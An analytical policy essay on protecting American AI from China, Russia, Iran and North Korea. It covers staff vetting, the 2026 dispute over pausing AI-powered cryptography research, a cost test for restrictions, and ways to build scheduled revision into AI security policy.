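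For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving never do. A separate analysis of the addresses on scientists' papers found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for some of the rise.

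Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design to study a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health's investigations of scientists' foreign ties. They followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had collaborators in China to those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations started, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others. The comparison accounts for influences that affected all international work, but not for China's unusually strict closure during the pandemic.

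Scientists who lose American funding keep their ideas, so the Federation of American Scientists argues that excluding people because of their affiliations makes a hostile country more likely to acquire both the person and the technology. Lieber's prosecution punished a crime, but China gained one of America's leading chemists when he took a post at a Tsinghua University graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

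Some members of Congress want to revive the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 to create a successor, but the Senate did not pass the bill, and House appropriators tried again in 2025. Supporters correctly point out that Chinese theft has continued, but prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, in 2024 without any such programme. Universities also have clearer rules than they did in 2018. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) lists common disclosure forms, a duty to report all research funding and a ban on joining malign foreign talent programmes. Telling scientists in advance what to report addresses most of the conduct at issue in the initiative's academic cases and frightens fewer people.

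### Three ways to vet staff

An AI company can protect its secrets by restricting access based on nationality, assessing the risk each employee poses, or limiting what any one employee can reach. In June 2026 the government briefly imposed the first method on Anthropic through a licence requirement for its two most advanced models. The requirement applied to the company's own foreign employees as well as its customers, so those employees also lost access until the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. According to The Information, officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

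Barring people by nationality is quick and cheap. It would have kept out Ding, but it would miss an American who sells secrets or a North Korean using an American's identity, and it excludes many honest people. If a developer employs 1,000 Chinese nationals, two of whom would steal from it, a ban stops both but shuts out the other 998. A background check that catches one of the two and wrongly flags 3% of the honest employees would put about 30 innocent people under suspicion. That is far better than losing 998, but because about 30 of the 31 people flagged would be innocent, a flag should lead to further investigation, not dismissal.

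Khawam and Schnabel made the case for vetting by individual risk in July 2026, in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence contractors and chipmakers have dealt with this for decades through technology control plans, which set out who may see what, and on what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel want AI developers to adopt such plans and match the depth of vetting to the harm each employee could do:

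- most staff need only a check of their immigration status and of official blacklists;
- those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities need a review of their travel, business ties and contacts abroad;
- the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards need the most thorough and continuous checks.

They also recommend logging employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Some cases would still require a licence. Certain exemptions cover citizens of partner countries but not of China, and the government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals access to technical data about weapons. Developers would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests, but not from using models in general.

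State law is another obstacle. California requires an employer that commissions certain background reports to tell the applicant about the inquiry and offer a copy. But Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it describes. Khawam and Schnabel suggest letting the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct, because applicants can't answer an accusation they never see. In 2015 prosecutors charged the physicist Xiaoxing Xi with sending China the design of a restricted device, then dropped the case after experts explained that the diagrams showed something else.

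Automated vetting could multiply these mistakes. The Pentagon plans to use AI to check the China ties of professors it funds. Experts warned in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) that a system misinterpreting research partnerships could also miss real espionage unless people make the final judgment.

Even an honest employee with a clean record can have parents in China whom the authorities could threaten. In 2020 American prosecutors charged several people with helping Beijing try to force a man in New Jersey to return to China, partly by flying his elderly father over to deliver a threat. The case didn't involve AI secrets, but the same method could work on an engineer. Vetting would miss this risk if it ignored relatives, but disqualifying anyone in regular contact with people in China would exclude almost everyone who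 calls home, and in practice become a ban by nationality.

Limiting access is the best answer to that problem, because a foreign service can't force people to hand over what they can't reach. A company can, for instance, require two people to approve any copying of weights and give researchers only the parts of a project they need. These rules apply equally to an American in debt, a coerced engineer and a worker with a false identity. They also give a foreign service less reason to threaten an employee's parents, but they slow down work. It is probably most sensible to limit access for everybody and reserve intrusive personal checks for the few who could move weights or switch off safeguards. A confidential way to report threats against relatives would also help, provided that employees who use it don't lose their jobs.

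### The dispute over encryption research

In December 2026 a dispute broke out over whether the government should restrict a whole line of research. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses don't affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer and use different mathematics. The companies had reported their findings to the government and were withholding their methods. On 2 December the NSA, which breaks codes and protects American ones, had urged an immediate move to the newer standards.

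On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November. The agency was also considering three lasting restrictions: government security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work, a requirement that the agency see any significant code-breaking result first, and limits on what commercial users could do. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and couldn't establish whether the restrictions would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

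The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *NSA backs AI firms in cryptography research row*, 2026). It said it was helping the companies resist foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The New York Times had separately reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop. A temporary pause therefore seems likely, while the permanent restrictions are still only proposals.

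The case for some control is serious. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. Publishing a working attack before banks and governments change their systems would help criminals and all four adversaries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. He called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it.

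Critics reply that other countries will do the same mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. He also doubted whether the NSA could be trusted with a first look, since outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). An agency that spies on foreign networks could have reason to keep a weakness secret instead of fixing it. Industry and independent experts also said that controls on the research would themselves harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

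History mostly supports Soghoian, but some secrets have lasted for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, found one of the main methods of modern encryption in 1973. Three researchers in the United States found it independently and published it four years later. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking codes, secret for longer. IBM knew about it in 1974, and outsiders published it only around 1990. AI will probably shorten such leads. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

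The proposed clearances would affect foreign staff most, because full American security clearances are normally open only to citizens. One source told Reuters that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the research to Americans. Either would depart sharply from American policy since 1985, which leaves basic research open unless the government has a specific reason to classify it.

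### A test for any restriction

Before adopting a restriction, a government or company should ask what it stops, whom it drives away, and whether rivals would reach the same result anyway. Suppose, as a rough example, that a theft would bring a rival six months closer, and a measure lowers the yearly chance of that theft from 10% to 5%. The measure then saves an average of 0.3 months of the American lead each year. If it also excludes enough researchers to slow American progress by 5%, the United States loses 0.6 months a year, twice what the measure saves. A limit on access that prevents as many thefts but slows the work by only 1% loses about 0.12 months a year, so it is worth adopting.

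If the rival would have discovered the stolen method within two months anyway, the saving falls to 0.1 months, and even the access limit isn't quite worth it. These numbers are invented, and they leave out some harms of both protection and theft. Researchers driven abroad may speed up a rival as well as slow down an American company, and a stolen model can do harm as a hacking tool even if it doesn't change who leads.

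Strict limits on who can copy model weights pass the test easily, because they drive few people away and a rival can't work out the same weights on its own. A general ban on Chinese-born staff would fail, because it would remove a large part of the workforce to stop a few thieves. Restrictions on publishing ordinary training methods also seem hard to justify, since rivals will discover many of them on their own and American developers learn from Chinese papers too.

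In the encryption dispute, withholding the details of attacks is much easier to justify under the test than halting the research. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so waiting to publish until other important users have also moved protects people and does little harm. Halting the research may stop Americans from finding the next weakness, and if Chinese researchers find it first, nobody will warn the banks. The NSA might know that no rival is close, which would make a short pause more reasonable, but it has not said so publicly.

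## Why the response must change as the threats change

A restriction that is worth its cost this year may be useless next year, for example because Chinese developers have worked out the hidden method for themselves. Account checks, chip rules and air defences also become more or less useful as attackers and defenders adapt. This is the basis of an argument that the United States should decide in advance how it will revise its protection of AI. The argument has four steps:

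1. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea threaten American AI in different ways.
2. The threats change as AI improves, as defenders block old methods, and because of events such as wars.
3. A response designed for one pattern of threats works less well against another.
4. The response therefore needs a built-in procedure for revising it.

### The evidence the argument needs

Differences between the four states support the argument only if they call for different defences. Iran's missiles and drones clearly need a different defence from Chinese distillation, since account checks can't stop an air attack. The case is weaker for hacking, because good security protects a file from all four states, whatever their reasons for wanting it.

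Showing that threats change requires dated cases and some care in separating new behaviour from newly disclosed behaviour. American agencies date the Chinese distillation campaigns to late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic publicly named three companies, so part of what looked like a new threat in 2026 was an old one that had become public. Other changes were real, such as using a model to do most of the hacking in an espionage campaign.

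The targets change as well. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's testimony to the House intelligence committee, gives two examples. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at four Russian airfields with about 117 small drones that it had secretly trucked into Russia, which suggests that distance alone won't protect a data centre in Indiana. On 22 July 2026 a routine power-line fault in Northern Virginia made data centres switch about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup generators, and voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago. There was no blackout, but a saboteur who could trigger such a switch could disrupt the grid in a way that was barely possible when data centres were smaller.

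If a measure worked against old threats but fails against new ones, that is evidence that the response no longer fits. Controls on exporting chips to China are a clear example, because they did little to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries.

Even if all this is true, it doesn't quite follow that policies should include a built-in procedure for revision. Governments can change a policy without one, and American governments often do. Supporters also have to show that planned revision comes sooner or follows the evidence more closely than unplanned revision, and that the improvement is worth the disruption. This is the weakest part of the argument, because AI policy offers hardly any direct evidence on it.

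### What American plans anticipated

President Biden signed the broadest of the earlier plans, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), on 24 October 2024. In it, he listed four methods that competitors had used to acquire American scientific knowledge: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking. He told intelligence agencies to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain, and the National Security Agency to develop rapid classified tests of whether AI models could speed up hacking.

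The main things to protect were "critical technical artifacts", defined as information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. These included model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. The definition also left room for future kinds of AI whose capabilities might depend on something else.

Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. Its 90-day deadlines had fallen two days after he took office in January 2025, so most of the work passed to an administration that had not written the plan.

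Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about building AI faster. The plan, which CNAS (2025) published with comments, also called for preventing theft and misuse and for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks". *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the plan's aim of helping companies resist "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The phrase "and others" could cover almost anything, but it gives agencies no specific threat to prepare for. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed a more specific section on government tests of whether frontier models create national security risks.

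Congress acts mainly through the annual defence act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the latest, which became law in December 2025. The act bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from any of the four states, with case-by-case waivers, and directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states. It also requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek, or its successors, from intelligence systems. That provision will probably become outdated sooner than the Pentagon ban, because it doesn't obviously cover Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi.

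Some of the act's deadlines are slow for such a fast-moving field. It gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to set up a team to assess AI models and until June 2027 to complete an assessment framework, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). By then the models that Congress had in mind will be well out of date. The act also creates a standing committee of senior Pentagon officials, which may do more to keep policy up to date. LawAI says the committee will form policy on advanced AI, including systems as generally capable as people.

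In June 2026 Trump issued two directives. The first, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up voluntary model testing. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that its testing provisions don't authorise compulsory licences for new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used other powers to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, so the government's policy as a whole is less voluntary than the testing programme.

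According to Bennet (2026) in *Tim Kosiba*, the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. He did not name the companies in the talks or confirm that any had given the agency an unreleased model. The NSA also wants to use the models in its own work, so it has a reason to seek access beyond testing. Its part in the dispute over encryption research shows how far its influence may extend.

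The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced NSM-25 on 5 June. Trump gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, staff vetting and the physical security of data centres. Agencies must also review their guidance every year.

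Opinions differ on how much the new memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from caution to speed, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the two June directives as a turn towards caution. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. His reading seems the best for protection against foreign states. Both presidents wanted the NSA to test models for hacking ability, worried about insiders, and ordered annual reviews. The clearest addition in the new memorandum is distillation.

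### Testing a plan from January 2025

NSM-25 was still in force in January 2025, so it can show how a plan would have fared if nobody had revised it after that date. The table compares its public text with three later events. A classified annex on adversaries' use of AI may have contained more.

| Later event | What the plan anticipated | What still helped | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on a large scale | Loss of valuable technical information, but not through customer accounts | Chip controls, since the copying company still needs chips | A way for developers to compare suspicious accounts |
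| Espionage run largely by a model | Models that speed up hacking | Tests of hacking ability, and victims' ordinary defences | Monitoring of how customers use a released model |
| Bombed data centres | Physical attack, in one definition | Customers' backups in other regions | Measures to protect commercial sites abroad |

Biden's definition of a critical technical artifact fits a large collection of a model's answers well, since the answers make its capabilities cheaper to recreate. But the plan's measures, such as closer screening of foreign investment, dealt mostly with people who get inside a company. A Chinese developer with thousands of customer accounts can collect those answers without investing in Anthropic or recruiting its staff. If the American agencies are right that the campaigns began in late 2024, a plan fixed in January 2025 was already out of date.

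The plan did better on espionage. Besides the NSA's tests, the Biden White House asked a civilian institute to test at least two frontier models before release, including for whether they could carry out malicious tasks on their own. A developer can learn from such tests that its model would be dangerous if misused, but not who will use it. Anthropic caught the hackers by watching how customers used Claude, which the plan did not require.

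NSM-25 defined AI security to include protection from "cyber and physical attacks", but its instructions on infrastructure were about permits, power and building more of it in the United States. Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were already operating when Biden signed it, and the war later made them targets. Three months after the first strikes, the Trump White House still referred only to "our Nation's data centers", which most naturally means those on American soil.

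These are hard tests because all three events surprised many people. A fairer sample would include insiders and state hackers, which NSM-25 named as threats and which are still serious. NSM-25's specific measures have become badly outdated, though its aims and broad definitions still hold up well. This supports the claim that a response becomes less suitable as threats change, but mainly for specific measures.

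The example is less encouraging about scheduled reviews. NSM-25 required agencies to review their guidance every year and report on their work for at least five years. But the first change to the memorandum itself came from a new president, nineteen months after Biden signed it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the change by calling NSM-25 "outdated" and complaining of "ideological mandates". Still, this unplanned revision added distillation within four months of Anthropic's public accusations.

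### Whether companies can live with changing rules

Companies object that they can't plan around rules that keep changing, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a good example. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and Congress set it to expire after ten years. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) describes how it expired in autumn 2025, leaving companies without protection for six weeks, and lapsed again at the end of January 2026. In February, Congress renewed it until the end of September. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a stopgap now keeps it in force until 11 December, and that banks, utilities and other industries want it to run until 2035.

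The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) has had four expiry dates in less than fifteen months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) noted that the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. This matters for AI because sharing information is probably the most promising defence against distillation.

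The lapses had little to do with new threats. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal. The objection is therefore strongest against revisions made at unpredictable times and for reasons unrelated to the threats. Congress could make the legal protection permanent and let agencies update what companies should look for.

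A simple calculation shows why some rules should change more often than others. Let *C* be the cost of one revision, *n* the number of important changes in the threats each year, *h* the harm per year from leaving one of them unanswered, and *T* the number of years between reviews. A change waits *T*/2 years for the next review on average, so the total cost per year is

*C*/*T* + *n* × *h* × *T*/2

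This is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/(*n* × *h*)). Suppose there are two important changes a year, each doing $120 million of harm a year until someone responds. If a revision costs $10 million, as it might for advice on spotting fraudulent accounts, the best interval between revisions is about three and a half months. If it costs $1 billion because companies have to rebuild data centres, the best interval is almost three years. The numbers are invented, but they show that companies are right to want stability most when they have to build things to comply.

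### Whether deterrence suffers

Deterrence works only if a rival believes that a threatened penalty will still apply when the time comes. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important AI security priority, partly because it would signal a credible commitment. If the penalties came up for review every year, Beijing could hope to wait them out. Washington gave it some reason for that hope by suspending a rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries about six weeks after introducing it, in a deal over rare earths.

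The best answer is to keep the commitment to punish theft constant while changing how it is carried out. Congress could require penalties for any country that steals model weights, but let agencies change how they detect theft and which sanctions they use. Writing with Horowitz, former NSA official Nguyen makes a similar case for the government's own use of AI, arguing that Congress should write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law.

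A fixed promise can also become unclear as threats change. If Washington had promised in 2024 to retaliate for any attack on American AI, nobody would have known in March 2026 whether an attack on a cloud centre in the Emirates counted. Occasionally and publicly clarifying the promise would probably strengthen deterrence.

### Whether revision follows the evidence

Officials may revise a policy for political reasons and present it as an answer to new threats. Outsiders can look for this by comparing editions of the Annual Threat Assessment, which the law requires every year.

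The 2024 assessment warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to generate fake content, according to Defense One. That year Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that Russia was using AI in its influence efforts in Ukraine. The 2025 assessment noted Russian deepfakes without describing their purpose or consequences. The 2026 assessment gave AI much more prominence but barely mentioned AI disinformation.

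The threat remained. Microsoft's count of cases in which foreign adversaries used AI to create fake content more than doubled between July 2024 and July 2025. The agencies could have argued that such content has little effect, and some academic tests would support them, but their assessment hardly mentions the subject.

Politics is a more likely explanation. The Trump administration and its allies had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content and had closed an important State Department office that worked on disinformation. Congress was moving in the same direction. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2026 defence act changed a rule on military recruiting contracts to exclude services that rate news sources for accuracy or bias, as NewsGuard does.

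Another change in the same assessments followed the evidence more closely. In March 2025 the U.S. Intelligence Community warned that growing cooperation among the four states raised the risk that fighting one would draw in others. Three months later the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and neither China nor Russia joined the fighting. In 2026 the agencies judged that talk of "adversary alignment" overstated the depth of the cooperation. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) summarised the trend since 2024 as adversaries increasingly aligning their capabilities and goals, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' judgment.

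The White House also changed course on the June 2026 testing order for reasons that are hard to connect with any foreign threat. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

One safeguard against political interference would be to make officials who drop a threat explain what evidence changed, and to let an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, check the explanation. This would be more useful than refusing to revise the policy, which wouldn't keep politics out because politicians wrote the original too. It would have made the omission of disinformation from the 2026 assessment harder to overlook, though it would not have forced the agencies to keep it in.

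### Whether strong security makes revision unnecessary

Security strong enough to stop any attacker could largely spare a developer from having to change its defenses against theft as the threats change. A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights, for example, doesn't become obsolete when relations with China or North Korea change. But such security does little against distillation, where the company copying the model is a customer, or against missiles.

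Even for theft, the standard for strong security changes as AI reduces the human work an attack requires. RAND's third security level should stop ten experienced professionals, and its fourth should stop a hundred specialists. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, ten of them can handle as much as 50 to 100 could before. They would still lack the skills and government help of a level-4 attacker, so the comparison exaggerates the change. But a developer whose defences could stop a team of ten in 2024 can't assume that the same defences will stop one now. Security designed without regard to the attacker's identity still needs revision when capabilities change, but political changes require revision much less often.

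### Ways to build in revision

Governments have seldom done this thoroughly. In a survey of American health, safety and environmental programmes published in 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few that both set out to collect new evidence and revised their rules in response to it. Individual parts of the idea have a longer record, though.

**Fixed review dates** are the simplest design, and they give companies notice. But a date doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, yet the agency kept its 1978 limit for lead for thirty years. It cut the limit by 90% in 2008, after an environmental group sued and a court set a deadline. Outsiders can't force annual reviews of AI policy this way, because the White House expressly denied them any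 right to enforce NSPM-11 in court.

**Triggers** start a revision when something measurable happens. For example, countries that catch southern bluefin tuna have set catch limits since 2011 with a formula based on new data about the stock. They tested the formula on simulated fish populations before adopting it. The estimated breeding stock rose from about 5% of its original size to about 20% by 2020, although earlier cuts in fishing also helped. Unlike the tuna, a foreign intelligence service might learn to stay just below a threshold.

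A trigger can also stop measuring what its designers cared about. An American programme for extending unemployment benefits in hard times relied mainly on the number of people drawing benefits. As a smaller share of unemployed people claimed them, the programme often failed to start in recessions, and Congress had to pass emergency measures. Triggers based on AI tests can go wrong faster. In March 2026 no public model could complete a British simulation of an attack on a company network, and by July the strongest completed a similar one six or seven times in ten. A trigger set at completing such an attack would have gone from covering no public models to covering the leading ones in about four months.

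The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is a capability trigger of this kind. It measures only hacking ability, so neither distillation nor the strikes in the Gulf would have set it off. Feith suggests another trigger, which would apply once a company's technology becomes important enough for foreign spies to want it. The government would then offer the company threat intelligence and security advice, and the company would take on obligations only if it accepted classified information or sensitive contracts.

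Incidents can be triggers too. After an air accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and makes recommendations. It can't write rules, but the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. This keeps the investigator separate from the regulator without letting the regulator ignore the findings. The design would suit attacks on data centres, which are hard to hide. It would work less well for thefts of model weights, because a company can keep a theft quiet or never discover it.

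**Expiry clauses** force a decision, though not necessarily a careful one. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent, with some added safeguards. Expiry suits restrictions, such as a pause on encryption research, better than it suits protections. When a restriction expires, people regain a freedom, and officials who want to keep the restriction have to make their case again. But when the information-sharing law expired, companies lost protection that nearly everyone wanted them to have.

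Using a common baseline and adding measures for particular threats resembles how hospitals control infection. Since 1996, American guidance has recommended basic precautions with every patient and extra ones for infections that spread by touch, droplets or air. The extra measures aren't always worthwhile. A 2018 review of studies found no rise in infections at hospitals that had stopped using additional gowns and gloves for patients with certain drug-resistant bacteria. Those hospitals had chosen to stop, so the result may not apply everywhere, but it shows how to test an added measure without weakening the baseline.

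For AI, the baseline would be the security that every frontier developer needs against any attacker, including limits on who can copy weights. Developers could add to this by sharing data on suspicious accounts to counter Chinese distillation, and by handing over laptops in person to stop North Korean applicants. They could also test chatbots on the obscure news topics where Russian propaganda is most effective, and keep backups outside the range of Iranian missiles. Each addition could have its own review date or trigger, so that officials could drop one without reconsidering the others. If the United States and Iran reached a lasting peace, for example, data centres in the Gulf might need fewer interceptors, but they would still need backups in case of fire.
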